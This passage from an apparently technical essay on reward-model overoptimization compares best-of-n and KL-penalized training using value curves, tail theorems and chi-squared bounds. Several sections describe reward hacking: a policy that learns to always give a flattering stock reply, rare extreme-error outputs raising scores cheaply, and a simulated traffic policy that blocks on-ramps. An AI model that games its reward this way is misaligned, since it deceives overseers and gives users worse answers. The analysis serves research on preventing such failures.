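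Expected value falls as the score rises exactly where the log density of scores is convex (bends upwards). The formula also shows how fast the expected value returns to its level under the base policy. If the errors follow a t distribution with d degrees of freedom, the density of scores falls like u^(−(d+1)) for large u, so m(u) is about (d + 1)/u, and doubling an extreme score roughly halves the expected gain.

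The table below gives m(u) for a standard normal V and three kinds of independent error. The t and normal errors have unit scale, and the double-exponential errors have rate 1.

| Score u | t errors, 3 degrees of freedom | Double-exponential errors | Normal errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 1.50 |
| 4 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 6 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
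| 10 | 0.41 | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| 20 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 10.00 |

At a score of 1, the three proxies are about equally informative. Up to a score of 4, a designer would need many graded outputs to tell the t errors from the double-exponential ones. The curve for t errors peaks at a score a little above 3, and beyond that a higher score is evidence of a worse output.

Cunningham, whose page is dated April 2026, collects everyday examples of this turning point. A lower price is more attractive until it is so low that it seems suspicious. A website experiment that finds a 2% improvement, with a margin of error of 1%, is persuasive, but one that finds 50% with the same margin probably has a configuration error. He notes in a footnote that the effects of website changes have fat tails and sampling noise is close to normal, so these two alone would give no reason for suspicion. The suspicion arises because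 mistakes in running the experiment have even fatter tails. A reward model's errors may have the same structure, with small inaccuracies on most outputs and an occasional output that it scores completely wrong.

Cunningham cites de Finetti and the review by O'Hagan and Pericchi alongside a textbook chapter by Nair, Wierman and Zwart on "catastrophes" (large sums due to one large term) and "conspiracies" (large sums due to many moderate ones). Kwa and colleagues take their description of heavy tails from an essay by Wierman on the same subject. So Cunningham's page connects the statistical literature to the probability theory behind the proxy theorems, although he doesn't discuss optimizing rewards.

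If the error has a log-concave density, meaning one whose logarithm never bends upwards, the value curve can't turn down, because the posterior mean never falls as the signal rises, as Vaeth (2024) notes in *Imprecision Attenuates Updating*. As with normal errors, this is because a higher score multiplies the posterior density by a factor that never decreases with v. Normal, logistic and double-exponential errors all qualify. Vaeth also proves that if value and error both have symmetric, log-concave densities, scaling up the error never moves the posterior mean further from the prior mean, whatever the signal. Under these conditions, a noisier reward model never raises the expected value at a given high score.

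This guarantee is more useful to a designer than Theorem 6, which holds only in the limit. Suppose that a reward model makes normal errors with a standard deviation of 1 on 90% of outputs and 5 on the other 10%, regardless of their value, and that the designer can't tell which are which. The combined error has a very light tail, so by Theorem 6 average value, m(u), must eventually grow without limit as the score rises. But it first rises to about 1.23 at a score of 3, then falls to 0.25 at 6, and doesn't get back to 1.23 until about 32. Up to 3, a rising score mostly reflects value. By 6, the output is over 99% likely to be one of those on which the reward model is unreliable. About 1.2% of outputs score above 6, so a designer who keeps the best of a hundred will usually get one at the bottom of the dip or just past it.

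To use Tweedie's formula, the designer has to know that V is close to normal, which requires grading some outputs by the true standard, and estimate the slope of a log density where there are few scores. If she can do both, she can check for a downturn using only the scores of base-policy outputs, whereas the theorems alone require her to know the tail of an error she can't observe.

### A simulation with known tails

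Kwa and colleagues tested their theorems on artificial data. They drew true values with a standard deviation of 2, from either a normal distribution or a t distribution with 10 degrees of freedom, and added independent errors to produce the scores. Most of the error distributions had a standard deviation of 1, so true value accounted for most of the variation in ordinary scores. They then kept the highest-scoring of n draws, for n up to 65,536, and repeated each setting 100 times.

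With normal errors, the winner's true value rose throughout. Lognormal errors and t errors with 3 or 5 degrees of freedom, each paired with both kinds of value, gave six more combinations. In five of them, the winner's true value rose at first and began to decline at an n of roughly 100 to 1,000. In the sixth, which combined t errors (5 degrees of freedom) and t values (10 degrees of freedom), the peak came much later. With errors from a Lévy distribution, whose tail is so heavy that its variance is infinite, selection never raised true value significantly above zero.

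They describe the results as consistent with Theorem 5, but the theorem doesn't apply to one of the combinations in which true value declined. That combination has lognormal errors and values that follow a t distribution with 10 degrees of freedom. The t density falls as the 11th power of distance, and a lognormal density eventually falls faster than any power. The value therefore has the heavier tail, so in the limit extreme scores come from extreme values and true value grows without bound. The simulation didn't come close to that limit. If the logarithm of the error has a standard deviation of 1, the lognormal density falls more slowly than the 11th power until the error is about 22,000 times its median. A designer who relied on the limiting tails would have expected true value to keep growing, but in the simulation it began to decline after at most a thousand or so draws.

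## The case that selecting on a score is only conditioning

Thomas and Kwa's threshold theorems describe a designer who accepts every output above some score. Developers more often keep the best of n outputs, or train a policy against the score with a KL penalty. A large class of such optimizers changes how often each score occurs, but an output that scores u still has an expected true value of m(u), as it did under the base policy. These optimizers therefore do not find bad outputs that a simple threshold would miss.

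Statisticians have argued over the closely related question of whether a Bayesian should correct an estimate after using the data to choose what to estimate.

### Dawid's argument

Philip Dawid's "Selection Paradoxes of Bayesian Inference" (1994) includes the example of an agricultural trial in which someone picks the crop variety with the highest measured yield and wants to estimate its true yield. Classical statisticians correct for the selection, because the highest of several noisy measurements is usually too high. Dawid argued that Bayesian posteriors need no such correction because they are "already fully conditioned on the data" (quoted in Senn, 2008, *A Note Concerning a Selection “Paradox” of Dawid’s*). Anyone who has all the measurements can already see which variety came first, so being told adds no information.

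Senn illustrated this with simulated drug trials. In each trial he drew ten true effects from a standard normal distribution and measured each with a normal error of variance 4. In 500 trials he picked a drug at random, and in another 500 he picked the one with the highest measurement. He fitted a line relating true effect to measurement in each group. The theoretical slope is 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2 for both groups, and he found 0.19 for the random picks and 0.20 for the winners. The winners had higher measurements and were better drugs on average, but a drug that measured 5 had an expected effect of about 1 however he picked it.

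The other nine measurements have no bearing on the winner because they add nothing to a prior that is already assumed known. Senn (2013), in *Dawid's Selection Paradox*, explains that someone who claims to know the prior's shape, mean and variance claims as much information as an enormous sample of true effects would give.

### When selection does matter

The same post by Senn contains a case where a Bayesian must allow for selection. An experimenter splits 200 measurements of a single drug into ten groups of 20 and reports only the highest group average. A developer would do something similar if she had an AI judge, whose ratings vary between runs, rate a single answer ten times and kept only the top rating. If the answer's true value and the error in each rating have standard normal distributions, an answer whose only rating is 2.5 has an expected value of 1.25. If 2.5 is the highest of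 ten ratings, the expected value is only 0.73. The developer's mistake was discarding the other nine ratings. If she had conditioned on all ten, she would have had nothing to correct. *A selection bias conflict and frequentist versus Bayesian viewpoints* studies the same problem using the example of a pharmaceutical company that publishes only the experiments with few failures.

Yekutieli (2008), in *Adjusted Bayesian inference for selected parameters*, gives a general rule for such cases. Suppose students' abilities and exam errors are both standard normal, and a college admits everyone who scores above zero. A professor who meets an admitted student with a score of 1 should expect an ability of 0.5. Yekutieli contrasts her with a high-school teacher who may predict ability only from scores above zero. He models the teacher's case by drawing a student's ability once, then redrawing that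 student's exam score until it is above zero. For a score of 1, the teacher should expect an ability of only about 0.1, because even weak students eventually get a lucky score above zero.

Yekutieli calls the ability "random" in the professor's case and "fixed" in the teacher's. For a fixed quantity θ, the posterior needs an extra divisor:

p(θ | y) ∝ g(θ) f(y − θ) / P(selected | θ).

For a random quantity the divisor cancels, and he agrees with Dawid that selection changes nothing. He disputes Senn's drug example because he thinks the effects of particular compounds are more naturally treated as fixed. If two drugs have measured effects of 0 and 2, again with error variance 4, the better-looking drug has an expected effect of 0.4 if the effects are random and 0.164 if they are fixed.

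Rasines and Young (2020), in *Bayesian Selective Inference*, object that one often can't tell which label applies, because nobody has specified how the parameters and data would be redrawn. They recommend adjusting for selection to be safe. Harville (2022), in *Bayesian Inference Is Unaffected by Selection: Fact or Fiction?*, also considers an alternative to the conventional view. In best-of-n, however, the redrawing is specified. Each new batch contains new answers with new scores, so true value and score are drawn together, and true value is random in Yekutieli's sense.

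#### Unknown parameters that several outputs share

In a second model, Senn assumed that the drugs belong to one chemical class with an unknown average effect. The other drugs' measurements then help to estimate the winner's effect, because they help to estimate the class average. In his example, the winner measures 3, the other drugs average 1 and the error variance is 1/2. If the drugs are unrelated, the winner's expected effect is 2. If there are 100 drugs and all have the same effect, his formula gives about 1. Even in this model, someone who has all the measurements learns nothing from the fact that this drug came first.

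Someone who has only the winning measurement does need to know that it won. Some prompts are easier than others, so the true values of answers to one prompt are related, like those of drugs in one class. Senn also simulated this kind of grouping and found that the lines for winners and random picks no longer coincide. Suppose true values have a variance of 1, half of it between prompts and half between answers to the same prompt, and errors are normal with variance 4. The best of ten answers to a prompt then has an average score of 3.26 and an average true value of 0.36, whereas randomly picked answers that score 3.26 have an average true value of 0.65. A random answer with such a high score probably belongs to an easy prompt, but the best of ten often reaches that score on an ordinary one. So m(u) has to be the curve for a single prompt.

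#### A wrong prior

Dawid's argument also depends on having the right prior, which matters more after selection. Yekutieli simulated 100,000 parameters with one noisy measurement each and selected the 932 with the most extreme measurements. When he used the distribution that had generated the parameters as the prior, his 95% intervals contained 95.3% of the selected parameters. With a flat prior, which treats every value as equally plausible, the intervals still contained 95.1% of all the parameters but only 65.4% of the selected ones. In a comment posted below Senn's article, Dawid warned that choosing by optimization can make a Bayesian analysis enormously more sensitive to the prior. García Rasines notes in *Selective Inference* that the posterior mean of a random quantity is unbiased under any selection rule, but only if it comes from the true prior.

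The winners' true values follow the real m(u), whether or not the designer knows that curve. If she takes scores at face value, she will overestimate the winners most, an effect decision theorists call the optimizer's curse.

### Best-of-n as an average of the value curve

A developer draws n answers to one prompt, independently, from a fixed base policy. Once we condition on all n scores, the true values are still independent of one another, and the i-th has density p(v | uᵢ). The scores alone determine the winner, with ties broken at random. Therefore

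E[V of the winner | u₁, …, uₙ] = m(u_max),

where u_max is the highest score. The other n − 1 scores affect the winner's expected value only because they have to be lower.

To get the average over many batches, let F(u) be the share of base-policy answers that score at most u, and q(u) the density of scores. If scores are continuous, the winner's score has density n F(u)ⁿ⁻¹ q(u), because any of the n answers could be the winner and the rest must score lower. The expected true value of best-of-n is then

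∫ m(u) n F(u)ⁿ⁻¹ q(u) du.

The factor n F(u)ⁿ⁻¹ is the ratio of an answer's probability under best-of-n to its probability under the base policy. It depends only on the answer's score.

If a new policy multiplies the probability of every answer by r(U), a function of its proxy score U, the average true value among answers with the same score doesn't change. Suppose two answers about bread dough both score 3. The right one has a true value of 2 and a base probability of 3%, and the wrong one has a true value of 0 and a base probability of 1%. Their probability-weighted average value is 1.5. If the new policy makes the right answer five times as probable, it must do the same for the wrong one, since their scores are equal. The probabilities become 15% and 5%, and the average is still 1.5.

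In general, r(u) multiplies every answer with score u equally and cancels when we condition on that score. The distribution of V given U = u is therefore the same under the new policy as under the base policy, and

E_new[V] = ∫ m(u) r(u) q(u) du.

The derivation assumes nothing about tails and holds however value and error depend on each other. So no method that selects only on the score can achieve an average true value above the maximum of m(u), however much computation it uses.

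| Method | New probability divided by base probability, at score u | KL divergence from the base policy |
|---|---|---|
| Accept scores of at least t | 1/P(U ≥ t) if u ≥ t, otherwise 0 | log(1/P(U ≥ t)) |
| Best-of-n | n F(u)ⁿ⁻¹ | log n − (n − 1)/n |
| Ideal KL-penalized policy | exp(u/β)/Z | E_new[U]/β − log Z |

In the last row, β is the penalty coefficient and Z is the base policy's average of exp(U/β).

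A step in a proof by Kwa and colleagues gives another reason to take score-only methods seriously. They split the KL divergence between two policies into the divergence between their score distributions and the average divergence between their outputs at a given score. Score-only reweighting of the base policy makes the second part zero. Changing the mix of outputs at a given score therefore adds KL divergence without raising the score. So whatever score distribution a developer wants, the policy that achieves it with the least KL divergence from the base policy is a score-only reweighting.

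### The ideal KL-penalized policy

RLHF with a KL penalty aims to maximize E[U] − β · KL. To find the best policy, define a candidate by multiplying each base probability by exp(U/β)/Z. For any other policy, a line of algebra gives

E[U] − β · KL(policy, base) = β log Z − β · KL(policy, candidate).

The first term on the right is the same for every policy. The second is at most zero, and equals zero only when the policy is the candidate. So if Z is finite, the candidate is the unique optimum, and it belongs to the score-only class.

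When value and error are independent, we can go further. The base policy's joint density of value and error is g(v) f(x), and the exponential of a sum is a product, so the new joint density is proportional to

[g(v) exp(v/β)] · [f(x) exp(x/β)].

Value and error are still independent, and V has the same distribution as if the developer had optimized true value directly with the same β. For normal V with mean 0 and variance σ², multiplying the density by exp(v/β) shifts the mean to σ²/β and leaves the variance unchanged.

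Under these assumptions, a noisier reward model doesn't reduce the gain in true value at a fixed β, but it does raise the KL divergence. If V has variance 1, the errors are normal with variance 9 and β is 1, the average score rises by 10 and true value by 1. The KL divergence from the base policy is 5 nats, of which 4.5 come from optimizing the error. As Kwa and colleagues mention, developers often adjust β during training to hold the divergence near a target. With a target of 5 nats, an error-free reward model would have raised true value by about 3.2 instead of 1.

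#### Theorem 4 and the moments it needs

Kwa and colleagues use their Theorem 4 to claim that, when error is independent and light-tailed, true value grows without limit as the penalty weakens. The theorem also assumes that value is light-tailed and has no upper bound. The factorization gives the result in one step, because multiplying g(v) by exp(v/β) moves the distribution of V ever further to the right as β shrinks.

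The step is valid only if the optimal policy exists, so Z has to be finite for every β > 0. For independent value and error,

Z = E[exp(V/β)] · E[exp(X/β)],

which means that V and X must both have finite exponential moments of every order. Kwa and colleagues' definition of light-tailed guarantees only some of them. For the double-exponential errors of the previous section, the average of exp(X/β) is infinite once β is 1 or less, which is why the objective had no maximum there.

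Let V be standard normal and consider policies that accept only scores of at least t. For large t, their average score is about t + 1 and their KL divergence is about t + 0.2. With β = 0.5, the objective is therefore roughly 0.5t + 0.9, which grows without limit as t rises. True value stays below 1, the ceiling of the value curve for these errors. Training on this objective could therefore keep raising the score after true value had almost stopped rising.

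If the score has a heavy upper tail, Z is infinite for every β, and no penalty coefficient yields an optimal policy. Kwa and colleagues prove that some policies then achieve arbitrarily high average scores with a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero. Suppose the chance of a score above u is 1/u³. A policy that increases the share of outputs scoring above a million from 10⁻¹⁸ to 10⁻⁵ raises the average score by about 15, with a KL divergence of only 0.0003 nats. When V is light-tailed, a divergence this small can barely change V's average, and this part of their argument doesn't require independence. They add that these are only one of many kinds of high-scoring policy, and that training may not find them.

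### One curve with different weights

Every score-only method averages the same m(u), but the results can be quite different. The previous section described a reward model that is unreliable on 10% of outputs, with a value curve that peaks at a score of 3, dips at 6 and then slowly recovers. For this model, numerical integration gives an expected true value of about 0.83 for best-of-10 and 0.45 for best-of-100, because the typical selected output moves from the peak into the dip.

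The ideal KL-penalized policy has an expected true value of exactly 1/β here, so it improves steadily as the penalty weakens, despite the dip. It reaches only about 0.40 at the KL divergence of best-of-10 (1.4 nats), and 0.51 at that of best-of-100 (3.6 nats). Best-of-n concentrates on a narrow band of scores, while the policy's exponential weights mix near-ordinary scores with very high ones from beyond the dip. To tell which method has done better, a designer therefore needs to know where each one puts its weight on the curve, as well as the KL divergence.

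### What the argument requires

The base policy must stay fixed as the reference, but repeating the optimization is not itself a problem. If one round multiplies probabilities by r₁(U) and the next by r₂(U), the result is still the original probability times a function of U. But if the developer retrains the reward model between rounds, the overall factor depends on two different scores, and the curve for either one alone is no longer enough.

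The comparison must also stay within one prompt, because even the ideal policy has a different normalizing constant Z for each prompt. Two answers to different prompts can therefore have the same score and still gain probability by different factors.

Finally, the optimizer must adjust each output's probability based only on its score. Best-of-n does this by construction, as does any procedure that reaches the exact optimum of the KL-penalized objective. A neural network that has not reached that optimum may not meet this condition, because a training step that makes one high-scoring output more probable also changes the probability of similar outputs, whatever their scores.

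## The case that a searching policy does more than condition

A designer who knows the value curve m(u) can predict the results of best-of-n. Her predictions may still be wrong for a policy trained on the same scores, because training can change how often high scores occur and how the policy gets them. A critic of the comparison with Bayesian conditioning can point to four differences between a nurse reading a thermometer and a policy searching for high scores.

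### Choosing how often to be extreme

Training usually maximizes the average score, which a policy can raise by very rarely producing outputs with enormous scores. This needs almost no KL divergence if the scores have a heavy upper tail, as Kwa and colleagues prove in their Theorem 1.

Their construction picks a threshold t and raises the chance of scoring above it from F̄(t) to c/t, where c is the rise in average score that we want, without changing the relative probabilities on either side. Outputs above t score more than t, so in the limit the average rises by at least c. The KL divergence is at most about

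(c/t) · log(1/F̄(t)).

With a heavy tail, log(1/F̄(t)) grows more slowly than t, so this KL divergence goes to zero. With an exponential tail of rate 1, log(1/F̄(t)) equals t and the divergence approaches c nats, or roughly one nat per point of score.

Suppose scores follow a t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom. The chance of a score above 1,000 is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁹, and such scores average 1,500. Raising that chance to 1% increases the overall mean by 15. The KL divergence from the original distribution is 0.01 · log(0.01 / (1.1 × 10⁻⁹)) + 0.99 · log 0.99, or about 0.15 nats. The table compares this divergence with those of other ways to get the same increase.

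| Policy | Rise in average score | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Accept only scores above 10 | 15 | 6.8 |
| Best of 1,250 | 15 | 6.1 |
| Score above 1,000 on 1% of outputs | 15 | 0.15 |
| Score above 100,000 on 0.01% of outputs | 15 | 0.0024 |

By their Theorem 2, the average of a light-tailed true value barely changes at such small divergences. If true value is standard normal, a divergence of d nats can raise its average by at most √(2d), which is 0.55 for the third policy in the table and 0.07 for the fourth. A developer watching the average score would see it rise by 15 in both cases.

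Theorem 3 extends the result to language models. A model writes by appending one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the score depends only on the finished text. Any reweighting of finished texts therefore corresponds to a policy that picks each next token with the probability it has among the reweighted texts. The theorem does not cover an agent whose environment has its own randomness, because that agent can't set the probability of every outcome.

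Kwa and colleagues expect a policy under a fixed KL limit to give up quality for score. They imagine a policy that can adjust the quality of its ordinary answers, how often it produces an output with an extreme error, and how extreme that error is. A rough calculation supports them. If 1% of outputs already score above 1,000, increasing that share adds about 94 points to the average score per nat of KL divergence. Raising the quality of ordinary answers by v standard deviations uses v²/2 nats, so the marginal gain is 1/v points per nat. This gain reaches 94 only when v is below about 0.01, so a policy that maximized its average score would leave quality almost unchanged.

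The best reply is that training may never find such policies. A policy that learns from its own samples would need about 900 million draws from the base to get one score above 1,000, and about 900 trillion to get one above 100,000. Kwa and colleagues themselves think it more likely that score and KL divergence both grow during training, in which case true value could still rise. Limiting the range of the scores also prevents a large rise in the average score at a small KL divergence. If all scores lie within a range of 10 points, a divergence of 0.0024 nats can't raise the average by more than 0.35 (by Pinsker's inequality, which limits how much probability can move for a given KL divergence).

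A defender of conditioning can add that the construction raises the probability of every output scoring above t by the same factor. This reweighting depends only on the score, so m(u) still gives the average value at each score. The threshold theorems fail to describe the policy only because they cover the case where all the weight is on extreme scores. This does little to help a developer who tests the fourth policy by reading 1,000 of its outputs, since she has a 90% chance of seeing nothing unusual.

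### Two routes to the same score

Suppose 10% of a base policy's outputs score 10, and the rest have a score and a true value of 0. Of the outputs that score 10, 90% have a true value of 10, and the other 10% only flatter the reader and have a true value of 0. Keeping only the outputs that score 10 gives an average true value of 9. A policy that has learned only to flatter also scores 10 every time, but its average true value is 0.

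Ordinary gradient training can produce this outcome. In the simplest case, each output y has its own adjustable number θ(y), and its probability π(y) is proportional to exp(θ(y)). Following the gradient of the average score changes θ(y) at a rate of π(y) times the gap between y's score and the average. For two outputs a and b with the same score,

d/dt log(π(a)/π(b)) = (π(a) − π(b)) · (score − average score).

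When two outputs have the same above-average score, the one that starts out more probable becomes even more probable relative to the other. A method that reweights outputs by score alone would leave the ratio of their probabilities unchanged.

Now suppose the flattering part is a single stock reply with a base probability of 1%, the excellent part is 90 answers with a probability of 0.1% each, and the remaining 90% is 900 equally rare answers that score 0. Excellent answers start out nine times as common as flattery, but each is only a tenth as probable as the stock reply. When I integrate the equations above, the stock reply comes to dominate. By the time it makes up 90% of all outputs, the outputs that score 10 have an average value of about 0.1, and only about 1% of them are excellent.

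*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) describes a related effect. If a poor output starts out more probable than the best one, giving it even a mediocre score can make the policy stall near it, which slows the rise in true value. Flattery may have a further advantage in a neural network, where outputs share parameters, because the same flattering phrases work on every prompt, while an excellent answer about bread doesn't help with a question about tax.

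The reply is that the exact optimum under a KL penalty reweights outputs only by their score, so it keeps the nine-to-one mixture however weak the penalty. Pure flattery would add log 10, or 2.3 nats, to the KL divergence without raising the score. The drift can also help the designer. If one excellent answer had been the most probable output with a score of 10, the average value would have moved towards 10 under the same equations. This gap therefore makes m(u) an unreliable guide to a trained policy, but not a consistently optimistic one.

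### Producing a score instead of observing one

A patient who dips the thermometer in hot tea can produce a reading of 41°C when their temperature is 37°C. The nurse's posterior given a reading of 41°C doesn't apply, because it assumes that the reading was produced in the usual way. Statisticians distinguish *conditioning* on an observed value from *intervening* to set it, which can break the link between a measurement and its usual causes.

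A reader of Thomas and Kwa's 2023 post applied this to a machine that writes alignment research. Suppose people rate papers partly by their source, which the machine can't change. To get a high rating, its papers must make up for their source in some other way, so they will differ from the papers that usually get high ratings. The usual relationship between rating and quality may then fail.

An invented example shows how far it can fail. Suppose a paper's rating is the sum of its quality, the persuasiveness of its wording, and a bonus of 2 if it comes from a famous laboratory, as half of all papers do. Quality and persuasiveness are independent and standard normal. Existing papers rated 4 have an average quality of 1.05, because 95% of them got the bonus. Those without the bonus have an average quality of 2. But if the machine takes ordinary papers without the bonus and adds persuasive wording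 until each is rated 4, their average quality is 0. If it raises their ratings to 4 by improving the research and leaves the wording alone, their average quality is 4.

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) describes a traffic simulator in which a policy controls a few autonomous cars among human drivers. Under ordinary driving, commutes tend to be shorter when average speed is higher. The policy trained to raise average speed blocked the on-ramps, so highway traffic moved freely while the cars on the ramps waited indefinitely.

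For a chat model, much of this gap disappears if the designer estimates m(u) from the base policy's own outputs. The same machine wrote all of them, so m(u) already includes a penalty for machine authorship, and best-of-n then only selects among papers the machine would have written anyway. Training may still change the mix of research and persuasion behind a given rating, which is the excellent-or-flattering problem again. This reply is weaker for the traffic policy, because its actions change the situations that it and everyone else later face.

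### An error that stays in the same place

A reward model that scores the same text twice makes the same error both times, whereas the nurse gets a new error if she takes a second reading. The reward model's error is a fixed function X(y) of the output y, and it looks random only because the base policy draws y at random. A policy can therefore learn from repeated feedback which outputs make X(y) large.

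Suppose the base policy produces an odd kind of text once in 10¹² outputs, and the reward model overrates it by 50 points. This adds 2.5 × 10⁻⁹ to the average squared error, which is too little for any test on sampled outputs to detect. Best-of-1,000 has about one chance in a billion of drawing such a text. A policy that finds a series of intermediate texts with rising scores could reach it and then produce it every time.

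Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, study how much harm can come from errors in a reward model when we know only its average squared error under the base policy, ε². They prove that the *regret* of best-of-N, its shortfall in true value relative to a better comparison policy, can be as large as about √(N · ε²), up to logarithmic factors. This can happen when all the error lies in a region that the base policy enters with probability 1/N, and the error there is ε√N. The average squared error is still ε², but there is about a 63% chance that at least one of N draws lands in the region. If ε² = 0.01, the root-mean-square error is 0.1, but choosing the best of 100 draws can lose a full point of true value.

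They also prove a limit on every possible method. Let C be the *coverage* coefficient of the comparison policy, which is the average, over that policy's outputs, of its probability for an output divided by the base policy's. For any algorithm, some true reward consistent with ε² forces a regret of at least

¼ · √(C · ε²).

A designer who trains her own reward model can't avoid this by collecting more data. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) proves that, for every learner, there is an admissible true reward under which regret is at least of order √(Cε), where ε is now the average squared error of the best available reward function. The bound also has a second term, which shrinks as the number of training examples grows.

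Knowing the largest error anywhere would help much more. If no error exceeds M in either direction, the highest-scoring output falls short of the best one by at most 2M, however long the search. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) gives a regret bound for best-of-N that depends on this largest error instead of the average. But a designer can't learn M by sampling, because even from a million ordinary outputs she would learn almost nothing about texts the base policy never produces.

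A defender of the comparison can object that these are worst cases, because the theorems let an adversary place the errors and nobody deliberately placed a real reward model's errors. A policy also can't learn about a region it never samples. This is a good objection for best-of-n, which draws fresh outputs from the base policy every time, so treating the error as a random draw is exactly right. It is less convincing for training, which has part of the adversary's effect because it moves probability towards outputs that the reward model overrates.

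### A bound on any search

One inequality covers all four gaps at once. Let L be an output's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the base. The *chi-squared divergence*, χ², is the base policy's average of (L − 1)², and coverage is simply 1 + χ². Since L averages 1 under the base policy,

E_new[X] − E_base[X] = E_base[(L − 1)(X − E_base[X])] ≤ √(χ² · Var(X)),

where the last step is the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality and Var(X) is the variance of the error under the base policy. True value is score minus error, so it rises by at least the rise in score minus √(χ² · Var(X)). Nothing here depends on how the policy found its outputs, or on whether error and value are independent. The variance must be finite, and the new policy must avoid outputs that the base never produces.

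In the excellent-or-flattering example, the error is 10 on 1% of outputs and 0 on the rest, so its variance is 0.99. Keeping all outputs that score 10 and always giving the flattering reply both raise the average score from 1 to 10. The first policy has a χ² of 9, so under the bound true value must rise by at least 6.0, and it rises by 8.1. The second has a χ² of 99, so under the bound true value could fall by as much as 0.9, and it does, from 0.9 to 0.

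Chi-squared divergence can also be large for policies that only rarely produce extreme scores, even when their KL divergence is small. Best-of-1,250 has a χ² of about 620. A policy that scores above 1,000 on 1% of outputs has a χ² of about 91,000. A policy that scores above 100,000 on 0.01% of outputs has a χ² of about 9 million, although its KL divergence is by far the smallest of the three. If a policy makes an output a thousand times as probable, that output is weighted by about 1,000 in χ² but only by log 1,000, or 6.9, in KL divergence.

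Laidlaw and colleagues prove a version that doesn't require score and value to share a scale. They call a proxy *r-correlated* if its correlation with true value under the base policy is r, where r is positive. Write ΔU and ΔV for the changes in average score and value, and σ_U and σ_V for the standard deviations under the base. Their Theorem 5.1 states that

ΔV/σ_V ≥ (1/r) · [ΔU/σ_U − √((1 − r²) · χ²)].

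The proof applies the same inequality to the standardized score minus r times the standardized value, a difference with variance 1 − r². A high correlation alone guarantees little. In the flattery example, score and value have a correlation of 0.94, yet the policy that always flatters does worse than the base.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, work out the exact worst case over all true rewards with correlation r. With a = ΔU/σ_U, it is

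ΔV/σ_V = r · a − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − a²).

The quantity χ² − a² measures how much the policy has moved in ways that don't raise the score. It is zero when L increases linearly with the score, and the gain in value is then exactly r · a standard deviations, however value and error depend on each other. Keeping every output that scores 10 meets this condition because there are only two possible scores, and the formula gives the actual gain of 8.1.

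Huang and colleagues arrive at nearly the same kind of policy by analyzing the worst case. Their algorithm weights each output in proportion to its score minus a cutoff, or gives it zero weight if its score is below the cutoff. With the right setting, the algorithm's regret matches the lower limit of √(C · ε²) up to a constant, and its guarantee does not weaken as the number of draws grows. Its weights depend only on the score, so it is a form of conditioning. A designer who worries about what a search might find can therefore choose not to search, and no other method would do much better in the worst case.

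### The price of staying close

These guarantees hold only near the base policy. If the base solves a hard problem once in a million attempts, a policy that always solves it has a χ² divergence from the base of about a million. With an error standard deviation of 0.1 points, the average error could then rise by 100 points. Liu and colleagues note that nothing limits how bad the true reward could be on outputs that the base never produces.

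Even close to the reference policy, the guaranteed gain may be small or absent. Laidlaw and colleagues show that their lower bound on the gain in value never exceeds √χ² × (1 − √(1 − r²))/r standard deviations. At a χ² of 1, that is 0.27 for a correlation of 0.5 and 0.63 for a correlation of 0.9. For every r between 0 and 1, they also construct an environment in which some policy improves both score and value but the bound never rises above zero, so a designer who maximized the bound would avoid harm but gain nothing.

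In practice, the approach did better than that. Laidlaw and colleagues trained policies on flawed rewards in five environments and penalized departures from the base policy in several ways. In tasks with many steps, they applied χ² to the *occupancy measure*, which records how often a policy visits each situation and what it does there. In their glucose simulator, giving slightly less insulin each time barely changes the distribution of actions but eventually takes patients far outside the healthy range. For chatbot answers, the action distribution and the occupancy measure coincide. The table gives the median true reward over five runs.

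| Environment | Base policy | No penalty | KL on actions | χ² on occupancy | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot (RLHF) | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | – |
| Tomato-watering gridworld | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

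Without a penalty, every policy ended up worse than the base policy. With the χ² penalty, policies beat the base everywhere, but in the pandemic simulator they achieved only about a tenth of the possible improvement. For the chatbot, the χ² penalty's advantage over the usual KL penalty was 0.13, less than the variation between the KL runs. These results somewhat overstate how well all the penalties work, because they use the penalty strength that gave the best true reward, which a designer with only a proxy couldn't identify.

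The designer would also have to estimate χ². Liu and colleagues found that policies trained with Laidlaw and colleagues' method still visited situations that the base policy never reached, because the network that estimates L had too little training to detect them. Training that network for longer reduced these visits. Liu and colleagues' own worst-case method also requires a value for r, and they know of no principled way to choose one. If the designer sets r too low, she guards against true rewards that nobody would hold, and the policy becomes too cautious to be useful.

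## The case that dependence between value and error matters more than tails

The chi-squared bounds hold however value and error are related, but Theorems 5 and 6, which use tails to predict the result of selection, require the two to be independent. A review posted below *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* calls independence implausible. The reviewer argues that people choose a proxy because it works in ordinary situations, and that the usual worry is that in other situations it will be unrelated or even opposed to what they want. Smiles on human-looking faces normally indicate happy people, but not in a world with far more imitation faces than people. An expert's opinion of a research proposal is normally reliable, but perhaps not if the proposal contains superhumanly clever manipulation. The reviewer doesn't expect such errors to behave like independent noise.

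Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, had already named this problem *extremal Goodhart*, meaning that selection leaves the region where proxy and goal agree. They distinguish it from *regressional Goodhart*, in which high scores are partly luck. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* was meant to study the regressional kind, which led naturally to assuming that value and error are independent, according to its co-authors' replies below the post. One of them thinks the extremal kind is more important overall. They defended independence only as a toy model, and Kwa and colleagues likewise concede that it "seems to be violated in practice".

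### What independence guarantees

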